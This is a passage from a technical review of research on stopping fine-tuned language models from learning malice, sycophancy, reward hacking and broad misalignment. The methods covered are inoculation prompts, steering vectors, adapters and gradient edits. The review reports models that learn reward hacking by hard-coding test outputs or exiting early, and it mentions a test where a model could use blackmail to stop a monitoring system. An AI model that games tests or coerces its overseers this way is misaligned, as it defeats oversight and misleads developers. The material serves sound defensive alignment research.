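Grant and colleagues repeated the initial measurement for six traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and for malice in three other models. The table gives the cosine before training and the trait score (0 to 100) after training. They matched the strengths again for each setting where they could. For pirate speech, capitals and optimism, the matching failed, so they kept strength 2 and three prompts.

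| Trait and model | Cosine: undefended | Cosine: inoculation | Cosine: steering | Score: undefended | Score: inoculation | Score: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.012 | 0.002 | −0.021 | 91.6 | 31.6 | 32.8 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.001 | −0.007 | −0.023 | 94.2 | 17.8 | 37.1 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.009 | 0.006 | −0.044 | 99.3 | 60.7 | 86.0 |
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.023 | −0.015 | −0.052 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
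| Capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.006 | −0.006 | −0.024 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimism, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.006 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 88.7 | 78.5 | 67.5 |
| Malice, Qwen3-4B | 0.019 | 0.007 | −0.023 | 90.4 | 2.2 | 42.2 |
| Malice, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.011 | 0.002 | −0.025 | 92.6 | 64.1 | 62.5 |
| Malice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.003 | −0.006 | −0.065 | 90.9 | 0.9 | 55.8 |

Steering made the signal attenuating in all nine settings, and always by more than inoculation did. Inoculation sometimes reversed the signal too, instead of only reducing it to zero. Its cosine was below zero in five of the nine settings, including pirate speech, where it was clearly negative. The difference between relief and counter-push may therefore be a matter of degree that depends on the trait and the strength of the prompt, rather than a fixed difference between the two methods.

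The size of the shift is also a poor predictor of how well a defence works. Steering produced the largest shift for pirate speech, followed by malice in Llama and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, but in the latter two cases the trained model still showed much of the trait. The clearest failure was hallucination, where the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0, even though the cosine turned negative at a strength of about 1.1 and the researchers trained at strength 9.

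A seventh trait, answering in Spanish, showed the opposite mismatch. At strength 2, the steering vector blocked the trait completely but barely moved the cosine, which stayed slightly positive at 0.0015. The cosine was strongly negative at strengths 1.5 and 3, and strength 2 fell in a narrow range between them where it was not, so measuring the cosine only at the training strength can be misleading.

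The signal also doesn't explain why training with a single inoculation prompt works better than training with several. For sycophancy, nine prompts used one at a time gave an average score of 5.6 after training, while a set of three gave 41.1. Yet the cosine for the set was −0.0064, within the range for the single prompts (−0.0112 to −0.0042). The researchers suggest that a fixed prompt works better because its effect is consistent from one training step to the next, which a measurement at a single step can't capture.

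### Predicting failures in advance

Despite these exceptions, the sign of the signal predicted some results before training. Grant and colleagues tested pirate speech and hallucination in Qwen3-4B. They used a slightly different statistic, which gives larger values because it averages the gradient over tokens before taking the cosine. For pirate speech, the cosine went from 0.195 with no defence to −0.141 at strength 3, and steering cut the score after training from 95.2 to 2.5. For hallucination, the cosine was already −0.141 with no defence, so steering had no amplifying signal to reverse, and the score barely changed, from 99.2 to 98.5. Inoculation still lowered the hallucination score to 56.3, so it must have worked through something that this statistic doesn't measure.

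Surprisingly, adding the pirate vector to the original Qwen3-4B at the same strength did not make it talk like a pirate (its score was 0.1). A steering vector can therefore protect against a trait without first making the model show it, much as some inoculation prompts protected Qwen-2-7B without making it cheat.

Results with Qwen3-4B also show that protection depends on having the right direction. When told to be evil, the model gave no answers that the judge scored as malicious in 1,000 attempts, and it nearly always refused. A vector computed from these answers captured the difference between refusing and answering normally, and training with it gave no protection. To get a vector that worked, the researchers had to record Qwen3-4B's activations while it read malicious answers from Qwen2.5-14B.

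Researchers can test the signal more strictly by using it to predict whether the vector for one trait will defend against another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the malice vector at strength 5 produced a strongly attenuating signal on both malicious and sycophantic data, with cosines of −0.037 or lower at the most affected layers. The sycophancy vector did the same on sycophantic data (−0.044), but on malicious data the cosine with the malice direction at layer 20 stayed positive (0.007). The malice vector should therefore protect against both traits, and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy.

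Training confirmed this. On sycophantic data, the malice vector at strength 5 lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. On malicious data, the sycophancy vector at the same strength lowered the malice score only from 91.7 to 81.4. The two vectors have similar lengths at layer 20, so a difference in dose doesn't explain why the malice vector had the larger effect.

The malice vector was still a poor substitute for the sycophancy vector, which reached a similar sycophancy score (56.2) at a strength of only 1.5. Strong steering with the malice vector also impairs the learning of capitals, so it might reduce sycophancy partly by impairing learning in general. The experiment covered only two traits, which isn't enough to tell. The signal is still a quick way to check a proposed vector, since measuring it takes one pass over a few hundred examples and no fine-tuning.

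### Most of the change lies off the trait direction

The cosine measures the gradient only along a direction chosen in advance. To see the whole change, Grant and colleagues computed the gradient on each of 200 examples with and without the defence, and took the difference. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for as much of the differences' squared length as possible. They skipped the usual step of subtracting the average first, because it would remove any change common to every example, which they wanted to detect.

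The first component accounted for 65.2% of the squared length with steering and 38.9% with inoculation. With steering, the second component accounted for only 3.8%. Steering therefore changes the gradient in much the same way on every example, as one might expect from adding the same vector each time. The effect of an inoculation prompt varies more with the text that follows it.

The dominant direction is not the trait direction, however. Its cosine with the malice vector was 0.254 for steering and 0.154 for inoculation. The share of a vector's squared length that lies along a direction is the square of the cosine, so only about 6.5% of steering's main component lies along the malice vector. We can also put a limit on the total. Even if everything outside the first component lined up with the malice vector as well as the geometry allows, the share would be at most

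0.652 × 0.254² + 0.038 × (1 − 0.254²) ≈ 0.078

At least 92% of the change that steering makes to the gradient is therefore in other directions. This is partly because, in the approximation above, adding v changes the gradient by εHv, and multiplying by H generally changes a vector's direction as well as its length. The main component is also nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector (a cosine of 0.082), so sycophancy doesn't account for the rest.

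The methods differ less at stronger settings. At strength 9, steering's first component accounted for 75.8% of the change, but its cosine with the malice vector fell to 0.154, almost the same as for a single inoculation prompt (0.152). Steering seems to produce a more concentrated change consistently, but its closer match with the trait direction depends on the strength. Most of what steering does to the gradient lies outside the trait direction, though a small component along that direction can still have a large effect, and forcing its sign during training changes how much malice the model learns.

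### Whether a prompt acts like a vector

A prompt also changes the activations of the text that follows it, so inoculation might be a form of preventative steering in which the prompt supplies the vector. To test this, Grant and colleagues turned the inoculation prompts into vectors. They used half of the malicious examples to measure the average shift that the prompts caused in each layer's activations, over the tokens after the prompt. At layer 20, this shift had a cosine of 0.61 with the malice vector, so the prompts move activations towards malice.

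The researchers then removed the prompts and trained with these vectors instead, adding one at each of the 28 layers with strength 1. The vectors protected the model, although the vectors from a single prompt did slightly less well than the prompt itself, with a malice score of 2.6 compared with 1.7. The vectors from the set of three prompts gave a score of 13.0, compared with 31.6 for the prompts themselves.

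If prompts and vectors worked in the same way, they should produce similar gradients. On the other half of the examples, the gradient under the prompts was less similar to the gradient with the vectors (average cosine 0.428) than to the gradient with no defence (0.665). This held at every layer, and for the single prompt (0.376 against 0.634). Weakening the vectors raised the similarity, but it was highest close to zero strength, where the vectors do almost nothing.

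Similar protection can thus come from quite different training signals, so the mechanism can't safely be inferred from behaviour. The signals probably differ partly because a prompt affects each token differently depending on its context, and averaging removes this variation. Grant and colleagues also point out that a shift added at an early layer carries through to later layers, where the method adds the full measured shift again, so the total may be larger than the shift the prompt causes. The test rules out only this way of imitating a prompt. A version that reproduced the prompt's activations token by token might match its gradient much better.

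### From gradients to changes in the model

All these measurements treat the activation gradient as a guide to how training moves activations. Training actually changes the weights, and the activations follow. Let θ be the weights up to the layer in question, gₛ the activation gradient at token s, and Jₛ the matrix of derivatives of that token's activation with respect to θ. One step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

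Δθ = −η Σₛ Jₛᵀgₛ

The activation at token t then changes by approximately

Δhₜ ≈ JₜΔθ = −η JₜJₜᵀgₜ − η Σₛ≠ₜ JₜJₛᵀgₛ

The first term involves the token's own gradient, but the matrix JₜJₜᵀ can change its direction. The second term adds the influence of every other token, because all tokens share the same weights. In a language model, the activation doesn't move straight along its negative gradient, because JₜJₜᵀ isn't a multiple of the identity matrix and the other tokens also affect the update.

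Grant and colleagues tested how closely the negative gradient matches the actual movement of the activations. They took a single step of gradient descent on each of 100 malicious examples, with and without a defence, then removed the defence and measured how the activations had moved. The movement had a positive cosine with the negative gradient, so the two partly agree. Steering turned the movement away from the malice direction in 88% of the examples at layer 16 and in all of them at layers 20 and 24. Inoculation did so in 67%, 93% and 93% of the examples at the same layers.

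This supports using the gradient to tell which way a defence shifts training, but not relying much on its exact values. The check also used a simpler setup than the main experiments, updating every weight with plain gradient descent. The main experiments train only LoRA matrices and use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Both differences could weaken the link further.

Nadaf measured the effect of an inoculation prompt on the weights directly, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The measurement starts from a margin M, which is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length, averaged over questions unrelated to the training data. If a step of training raises M, it makes the model more inclined to give misaligned answers in general. The first step of Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, moves every weight by nearly the same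 amount, so only the sign of each weight's gradient matters. The effect of that step on the margin is

R = ∇M · u, where u = −sign(∇L)

Nadaf preceded the training examples with a framing that made the bad behaviour unsurprising, and compared it with a placebo, a scrambled text of the same length. The framing lowered R by 1.48 million relative to the placebo, with an uncertainty range of 1.23 to 1.73 million. (The numbers are large because u has an entry of 1 or −1 for each of billions of weights.) The placebo's effect was about a tenth as large, so the framing's meaning matters, not just the extra text. A version of the measure that ignores gradient size gave the same result, which suggests that the framing changes the direction of learning and doesn't merely slow it.

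This agrees with Grant and colleagues' finding for neutral prompts, in a larger model and without relying on a persona vector. But the effect seems small next to the total. A first step on insecure code with no framing had an R of about 17.8 million, and one on harmless conversation had an R of 21.0 million. Most of R therefore reflects something any fine-tuning does, and only differences between closely matched conditions are informative about misalignment.

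Nadaf did not train models with the framing to the end, and another of Nadaf's experiments suggests that R at the first step may not predict how misaligned they would have become. The first step on insecure code had an R about 1.3 million higher than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. After 375 steps, however, the models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers less often (2.25% to 5.25% of the time) than those trained on the teaching material (6% to 8%).

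## Whether the added trait explains the data away

If relief is right, adding the cue should lower the loss on answers with the trait before any training.

Bhalla and colleagues express this idea in terms of probabilities. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and let p₁(y) be the probability it gives to the same answer with the cue present. The cue's contribution is

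A(y) = log p₁(y) − log p₀(y)

A(y) is the amount by which the cue lowers the loss on the answer y. If matching the training data requires a probability of q(y), ordinary training has to raise the log-probability of y by log q(y) − log p₀(y). With the cue present, training only has to raise it by log q(y) − log p₀(y) − A(y).

In an invented example, the starting model gives a malicious answer a probability of 1%, and matching the data requires 40%. Ordinary training has to make the answer 40 times as likely. If a prompt raises the probability to 20%, training only has to double it. If the prompt raises it to 80%, training has to halve it, which is counter-push. The calculation assumes that what the model learns with the prompt carries over fully when the prompt is removed, so it leaves out conditioning.

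### The loss on malicious answers

Grant and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's loss on their harsher malicious data before fine-tuning. They averaged the loss over all tokens except those in the prompt, and it is given in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural).

| Added to the model | Loss (nats per token) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 | – |
| Inoculation prompts (set of three) | 3.358 | −0.345 |
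| Neutral prompts | 3.831 | +0.128 |
| Malice vector, strength 2 | 3.968 | +0.265 |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 | +0.235 |

The inoculation prompts, which asked for malice, raised the log-probability of the answers by an average of 0.345 nats per token, making each token about 1.4 times as likely. Neutral prompts made the answers harder to predict, so the gain relative to them was larger, at 0.473 nats.

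Among prompts, a lower loss was associated with better protection. Models trained with a neutral prompt kept 95% of the malice that undefended training produced, and those trained with a random sentence kept 97%. Prompts asking for sycophancy gave mixed results, with malice scores from 12.1 to 84.0, so a prompt can sometimes protect against a trait it doesn't name.

Steering vectors don't follow this pattern. The malice vector and the random vector raised the loss by almost the same amount, but only the malice vector protected the model. So steering at strength 2 can't work by making the training answers less surprising overall.

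When Grant and colleagues varied the steering strength, the loss was lowest near 0.75, still below the undefended level at 1, and above the undefended level at higher strengths. Malice after training fell as the strength increased, from 91.7 with no defence to 63.3 at strength 1, 44.5 at 1.5, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. About two-thirds of the total reduction in malice came at strengths above 1, so the lower loss might explain the modest protection from weak steering but not most of the protection from strong steering.

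A malicious answer contains many ordinary words. A vector could make the malicious words easier to predict and the ordinary ones harder, and these averages might not show the improvement. Grant and colleagues did not measure the loss on the malicious words separately.

### Why the loss is lowest where the signal reverses

The previous section described how steering reverses the training signal along the trait direction. This reversal and the minimum in the loss are mathematically connected. Steering replaces the activation hₜ at each token t with hₜ + εv, and the strength ε affects the loss only through these activations. If ε increases by a small amount δ, every activation moves by δv. Let gₜ be the activation gradient at token t, including that token's effect on the predictions that follow it. The movement at token t then changes the loss by about δ(gₜ · v). Adding up the tokens and dividing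 by δ gives

dL/dε = Σₜ gₜ · v

The left side is the slope of the loss with respect to steering strength. The right side is the sum of the inner products between the activation gradients and the steering vector v. Training follows the negative gradient, so the signal along v has the opposite sign to the slope. The signal is amplifying while the loss is falling, because moving further along v would reduce the loss, and attenuating once the loss is rising. It switches at the minimum, where the slope is zero.

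Grant and colleagues checked this on 44 curves, using two vectors, two datasets and several prompts, with strengths from −6 to 6. On every curve, the summed inner products changed sign within 0.06 of the minimum. This agreement shows that the loss and the gradient measure the same effect, so a rising loss and an attenuating signal don't count as independent evidence for counter-push. The agreement itself isn't evidence for relief or counter-push, because the identity holds for any vector and any smooth loss.

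The cosine they use elsewhere matches the slope less exactly because it weights every token equally and leaves out the prompt's tokens. It changed sign within 0.41 of the minimum (median distance 0.18), nearly always on the side closer to zero strength. The match holds only near the minimum. For the trait of answering in Spanish, the loss briefly stops rising around strength 2, which explains the near-zero cosine there.

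The position of the minimum is informative, because it shows how much of the vector the data can absorb before the loss starts to rise. With the inoculation prompts also present, the minimum for the malice vector moved from 0.75 to 0.25. Along this direction, the prompts seem to do the work of a vector with a strength of roughly 0.5. This fits a formula that Bhalla and colleagues take from earlier work by Bigelow and colleagues, in which a prompt and a vector make separate contributions that add up:

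log-odds of the trait = starting log-odds + evidence from the prompt + γε

Here γ is the effect of one unit of steering strength. The formula applies only while the interventions are small enough to change the model's predictions in a regular way.

Most of a prompt's benefit seems to come from changes outside the malice direction. If the prompts worked only by supplying this much of the malice vector, they should protect less well than steering at strength 1, but they protected much better, with a malice score of 31.6 compared with 63.3. They also lowered the loss more than the vector did at its best strength.

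### A one-dimensional example

A simplified model shows how relief turns into counter-push as the strength increases. This is an illustration, not a description of a real network. Suppose an activation has only one number, which measures the trait and starts at 0. Matching the data requires it to be c. Steering supplies s, the weights learn w, and the loss is

L = ½(w + s − c)²

Training lowers the loss to zero by setting w = c − s. When we remove the vector, the activation is w. With c = 6, different amounts of steering give these results:

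| Steering supplies (s) | Loss before training | Signal before training (c − s) | Trait after training (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | +6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | +4 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | −4 | −4 |
| 14 | 32 | −8 | −8 |

When s is below c, the weights learn only the difference. When s equals c, they have nothing left to learn. When s is above c, they learn to counteract the excess, so removing the vector leaves the trait below its starting level.

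The initial loss is the same for s = 2 and s = 10, although s = 2 leaves some of the trait and s = 10 pushes it below zero. Counter-push begins at s = 6, but the loss doesn't exceed its undefended level of 18 until s is greater than 12, so a cue that lowers the loss may still be strong enough to cause counter-push. To rule this out, researchers also need the sign of the signal.

The example correctly predicts one result with real models. A model that already has the trait starts at w = 6 instead of 0, but training with the vector still ends at c − s, so steering should remove as much of an existing trait as it prevents in a model that starts without it. Grant and colleagues found roughly this when they further trained an already malicious model on the harsher data. Compared with undefended training, steering lowered the malice score by 8.9 points at strength 0.5 and by 88.4 points at strength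 9, close to what the same strengths prevented in the original model. A prompt, unlike the vector, doesn't add a fixed amount of malice, and inoculation did not follow the pattern. Sets of one to ten prompts lowered the score by at most 1.6 points.

The example also wrongly predicts that the trait will be absent after training at the strength where the loss is lowest, and below its starting level at higher strengths. In Qwen, the loss was lowest near strength 0.75, but the model trained at strength 1 still had a malice score of 63.3. A real model can learn malice through many directions. Different tokens also need different amounts of the vector, so a single shift can be too large for some and too small for others, even when the average signal is zero.

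### Changes in probability during training

Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment with capitalised Spanish answers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to track what the model learns during inoculation. Over the course of training, they measured the log-probability of ten answers that showed only one of the two traits, under a neutral system prompt that asked for a single word. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the log-probability of capitalised English answers quickly rose to near zero (a probability near 1), while that of lower-case Spanish answers soon stopped rising.

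So the model learned writing in capitals as a general habit but didn't learn Spanish the same way. Relief predicts this, but so does conditioning, because the researchers tested the model without its training prompt. They measured the result of training, whereas Grant and colleagues' loss figures show how the prompt changed the task at the start.

A second experiment separates the two explanations better. Tan and colleagues first trained the model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob." and in capitals when it was "You are Alice." They then used these sentences as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob." worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but only if the model had already learned to associate Bob with Spanish. A model could use the sentence as a trigger equally well with or without that association, so plain conditioning doesn't explain the difference.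 "You are Alice." had a weaker effect, and the log-probability of lower-case Spanish levelled off at about −5, a probability below 1%. A learned association can therefore make a sentence work as an inoculation prompt, though not reliably.

In experiments on insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error prevented broad misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the error failed to prevent it. Wichers and colleagues report that more passes through the data sometimes weakened the protection. We would expect this if a prompt accounts for only part of the trait and longer training teaches the model the rest.

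### Inoculation adapters

*Inoculation Adapters* tests relief with a cue that is neither a prompt nor a fixed vector. Riché, Tan and their co-authors first train a LoRA on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze this inoculation adapter and attach it to the model while they train a second LoRA on the real task data. Afterwards they discard the first adapter and keep the second:

during training: W + Δtrait + Δtask

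after training: W + Δtask

Here W is the original weights, and the second stage of training changes only Δtask. If the frozen adapter already produces the trait, training should push Δtask less toward producing it.

In one experiment, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in French, using examples that also gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations that another model had rewritten to include severe misalignment. The adapter reduced emergent misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model learned to answer in French about equally well with either method. The adapter therefore protected against the extreme sports data without having been trained on that topic.

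In *Inoculation Adapters*, attaching the adapter lowered the initial loss in most of the nine experiments, as the relief explanation predicts. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection. An adapter for an unrelated trait gave some protection, but much less than the matching adapter, and it also weakened the trait the researchers wanted the model to learn. The researchers suggest that the model may have tied both traits to the presence of the unrelated adapter.

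In one test, all the training answers were in French and encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter by an amount based on its position in the word. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because no prompt could make the model use the cipher before training. When the researchers used an adapter that had already learned the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training. Relief explains this well, since the adapter accounted for the cipher and left the new weights to learn French.

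Adapters also protected against hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request, and against sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions poorly. Preventative steering succeeded in two of these three hard cases. Protection seems to require a cue that produces the trait, whether or not a prompt could do so.

However, the researchers didn't measure whether the adapters overshot, and the one-dimensional example shows that a lower loss is compatible with counter-push. They also suggest that anything the new weights learn about the trait may depend on the frozen adapter and stop working without it. That would be a form of conditioning in which the trigger is the adapter, not something a user can type. The basic version of the adapters also kept less of the wanted trait on average than prompting or steering did, and erased it in the comparison on extreme sports in *Neologism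 Inoculation Prompting*.

### Whether the model needs a reason

Another explanation is that an inoculation prompt works by telling the model why the behaviour is acceptable. Suppose a model learns to cheat on coding tests. If cheating breaks the rules, training may also teach the model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. But if the prompt says that cheating is allowed here, the model can learn to cheat without learning any wider lesson.

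This account came from work on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Models trained this way can learn reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the intended task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a prompt presenting reward hacking as acceptable let models learn to hack without becoming broadly misaligned.

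In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from fixed answers, a cue can protect the model without explaining the behavior in the data. Steering vectors and inoculation adapters both protect it, though neither contains a description of the situation. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also protects it, although it attributes the behavior to the assistant's character instead of excusing it.

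In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with a single invented token, which they had trained on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. Qwen3.6-27B scored 78.4 out of 100 for gaming the task's metric after undefended training on reward hacks. An English inoculation prompt lowered the score to 15.5, and the token lowered it to 15.4. The token worked less well against sycophancy. The model affirmed a user's wrong answer 27.4% of the time after training with the token, 20.1% with the English prompt, and 29.8% with neither. However, half of the training examples showed good answers without the token or prompt, so the model could also learn to separate the two cases. Africa and Holmes conclude that the token hides the trait instead of deleting it, so this result counts against the need for an explanation but isn't good evidence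 for relief.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found across seven experimental setups that part of the apparent benefit of inoculation can come simply from testing the model in a different context from the one it was trained in. They could not say how large this part is, and it seems to vary greatly with the setup. Grant and colleagues found almost no protection from neutral prompts, so conditioning on an arbitrary cue had little effect in their experiments, but it may have a stronger effect elsewhere.

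The opposite test is to give the model the reason without the prompt. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, defended this view in debate, and judged its own hacks more leniently. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, where it could score well by ending the program early or hard-coding the expected outputs.

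The model's misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four training runs with the documents and between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs without them, so the documents did not protect it. A prompt presenting hacking as aligned behaviour kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to hack. Some of the extra misalignment was present before reinforcement learning, mainly on a test where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Excluding that test did not change the overall result.

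The best defense of the account based on reasons comes from Jose and Stastny, who suggest that the model may have learned to say that hacking is acceptable without losing its older association between hacking and misalignment. The documents may even have strengthened that association. In another experiment, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views made the model adopt those views after it learned to hack, so this kind of training can create new associations even if it is less effective at replacing old ones. A model that fully accepted the explanation might still have been protected. But one of the prompts that approved of hacking worked unreliably on the document-trained model, which is surprising if agreement between the prompt and the model's beliefs protects it.

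Another reply is that reasons may matter more in reinforcement learning than in the supervised experiments with adapters and tokens. A model told that hacking is acceptable may write different reasoning from one that hacks against instructions, and training then reinforces that reasoning along with the hack. Supervised training on a fixed set of answers removes this difference. Some evidence suggests that the instruction doesn't need to excuse the hack in reinforcement learning either. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, two Qwen models trained with an instruction pointing to a loophole used it nearly 100% of the time, but almost stopped when the researchers removed the instruction. This experiment measured only hacking, though, and the account based on reasons is mainly about the broader misalignment that can follow from hacking.

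The two accounts can also overlap. Telling a model that insecure code is for a security class makes the code less surprising, and so does telling the model that it is malicious. Either prompt could lower the loss, so that training pushes the model less towards being malicious in general. Explaining the data may therefore be one way to relieve that pressure. Researchers could test whether an explanation does anything more by comparing prompts that lower the loss equally but differ in whether they excuse the behaviour.

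## Experiments that edit activations and gradients during training

Steering and inoculation both change the training signal along the trait direction, and both reduce the trait, but this doesn't show that the first effect causes the second. At least 92% of the change that steering makes to the gradient lies in other directions. Some of that change could be reducing the trait, with the reversal along the trait direction only a side effect. The size of the reversal was also a poor predictor of how well steering worked.

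To find out whether a component of the signal affects how much malice the model learns, researchers need to change only that component during training. If it does have an effect, editing it should change the final malice score, and the same edit along a random direction should not. Editing the gradient alone changes how each example updates the weights but not what the model predicts at that moment. Editing the activations changes both.

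### Forcing the sign of the gradient

Grant and colleagues edited the gradient as it travelled back through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Let g be the negative activation gradient at one token and u the unit vector along the malice direction. The signal along that direction is s = g · u, which is positive if training would push the activation towards malice. In each run, the researchers replaced g in one of these ways:

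attenuate: g′ = g − su − |s|u

amplify: g′ = g − su + |s|u

neutralize: g′ = g − su

Subtracting su removes the gradient's component along the malice direction. Attenuating then adds back a component of the same size that always points away from malice, while amplifying adds back one that always points towards it. In the earlier three-number example, u was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the negative gradient was (1, 0.5, −2), so s is 1. Neutralizing gives (0.4, −0.3, −2), which has no component along u. Attenuating gives (−0.2, −1.1, −2), which has the same length as the original but a signal of −1. Amplifying does not change this gradient, because its signal is already positive.

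The researchers made the edit at every token and at the output of all 28 layers, during one pass through the harsher malicious data. They did this with no defence, with the malice vector at strength 2, and with the set of three inoculation prompts. The table gives the malice scores after training.

| Defence | Direction edited | No edit | Attenuate | Amplify | Neutralize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
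| None | Malice | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| None | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Steering | Malice | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Steering | Random | 23.6 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| Inoculation | Malice | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Inoculation | Random | 1.2 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

With no defence, forcing the signal away from malice cut the malice score from 90.0 to 0.5, although the model was training on the same malicious answers. The same edit along a random direction had almost no effect. Amplifying the signal made a model malicious even when it trained on ordinary helpful answers, with a malice score of 97.7 compared with 0.0 without the edit. The sign of the signal along the malice direction can therefore determine whether a model becomes malicious.

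This doesn't mean that models normally learn malice through that signal. Forcing the sign at every token trains the weights to push activations one way along the malice direction, regardless of the training data. Adding the malice vector to a finished model makes it malicious, so we would expect the same effect from weights that have learned to produce a similar shift.

Neutralizing is a better test of normal learning because it removes the signal without adding an artificial one. With no defence, it made almost no difference (89.6 compared with 90.0), so the model can learn malice without any direct signal along this direction. It may have learned through other directions. Its activations may also have still moved along the malice direction, because weight updates from the rest of the gradient can shift activations in any direction. Measuring the projection after neutralized training would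 help distinguish these possibilities.

Inoculation brings the signal along the malice direction close to zero. Neutralizing sets it to exactly zero and gives no protection, so the near-zero signal can't explain why inoculation works. Neutralizing during inoculation also barely changed the malice score (1.1 compared with 1.2). Inoculation must therefore protect the model through other parts of the gradient. These results rule out a narrow version of relief, in which the prompt works by removing the signal along one direction, but they fit the broader version, in which the prompt makes malicious answers easier to predict in many ways at once.

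Steering depends more on the signal along the malice direction. Neutralizing that signal raised the malice score from 23.6 to 43.2, while neutralizing a random direction gave a score of 20.8. Steering lowered the score by 66.4 points in normal training and by 46.4 points when the signal was neutralized in both the steered and unsteered runs, so about 70% of the protection remained without that signal. Most of the protection seems to come from the vector changing what the later layers receive, which alters the rest of the gradient.

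Forced amplification overcame both defences on malicious data, with malice scores above 90. On harmless data, the peak malice score was 98.4 with no defence, 73.6 with inoculation and only 1.0 with steering. It isn't clear why steering withstood amplification on harmless data but not on malicious data. The rest of the gradient may also push the model toward malice when the data are malicious, leaving the vector more to counteract.

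### Limits of sign-forcing

Amplification made the model's answers much less coherent. On a scale from 0 to 100, scored by another model, coherence fell from 89.4 to 31.0 in the undefended run on malicious data and was 47.5 at the end of the run on harmless data. Some of those high malice scores therefore come from a model whose answers barely make sense. Attenuation did much less harm, leaving coherence at 81.8, so its effect on malice is easier to trust.

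The runs were also shorter than those in the main experiments, with one pass through the data instead of three. Inoculation with three prompts left a malice score of 1.2 after one pass, but 31.6 after three. Neutralizing was therefore tested only while inoculation was working almost perfectly, so the results don't show how the model becomes malicious later in training despite inoculation. Small differences in the table also mean little, since editing a random direction moved some scores by 6 or 7 points.

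Longer runs weren't possible because sign-forcing eventually destroys the model. When Grant and colleagues forced attenuation for three passes, the loss fell to 2.03 and then climbed to 7.61. The finished model produced meaningless strings of common words. Its projection on the malice direction went from −22.8 to −859.8, while undefended training moves it by about 6 units.

In ordinary training, some tokens push the activations towards malice and others push them back, and these pushes shrink as the model learns to fit the data. Sign-forcing makes every token push in the same direction, so nothing cancels out and the activations keep moving. Extreme steering causes a similar collapse, with coherence falling to zero in every run at strengths of 100 and above. At strength 2, the model can adapt to the vector while still fitting the data, and the push-back fades. Sign-forcing imitates only the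 strong push-back at the start of steering, before the model adapts.

### Holding a subspace out of the activations

Nadaf edited the activations instead, using the reckless-speaker directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These came from the model before any fine-tuning, so they can't simply reflect what the harmful data taught it. Nadaf took up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. If Q is the matrix whose columns are the directions at one layer, that layer passes on

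h′ = h − QQᵀh

instead of h. The later layers then receive nothing along those directions, at any token. The gradient passes back through the same operation and loses the same components, so this edit includes a form of neutralizing. Nadaf kept the projection in place throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice, then removed it and tested the model normally.

Fine-tuning without the projection produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27.7% of the time (uncertainty range 21.3% to 34.6%), while none of the 2,100 test answers was misaligned with it. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 with the projection, so the drop in misaligned answers didn't come from making the model incoherent.

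The reckless-speaker directions overlap with the direction for ordinary assistant behaviour, so removing them might have disturbed that behaviour in general. To check, Nadaf took the assistant direction out of the subspace and repeated the training, and the rate was still 0.0%. However, the random control is weaker than it looks, for the same reason as in Nadaf's test-time removal.

The projection also stopped the model from learning its narrow task. Nadaf had decided in advance that the rate at which the model gave the kind of harmful advice in its training data should change by no more than 5 percentage points, but it fell from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf measures both narrow and broad misbehaviour with the same alignment score, so a model that gives only good advice gets zero on both. A model trained on harmless data under the same projection learned its task fully, but Nadaf doesn't treat this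 as independent evidence because that task relies on the same score too.

Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice in one field may already be part of the trait that the directions encode. In that case, no edit could remove the trait and keep the task. The projection may also have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, which would prevent misalignment but could make the model worse at writing fiction or recognising bad advice. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still play such a character after this training.

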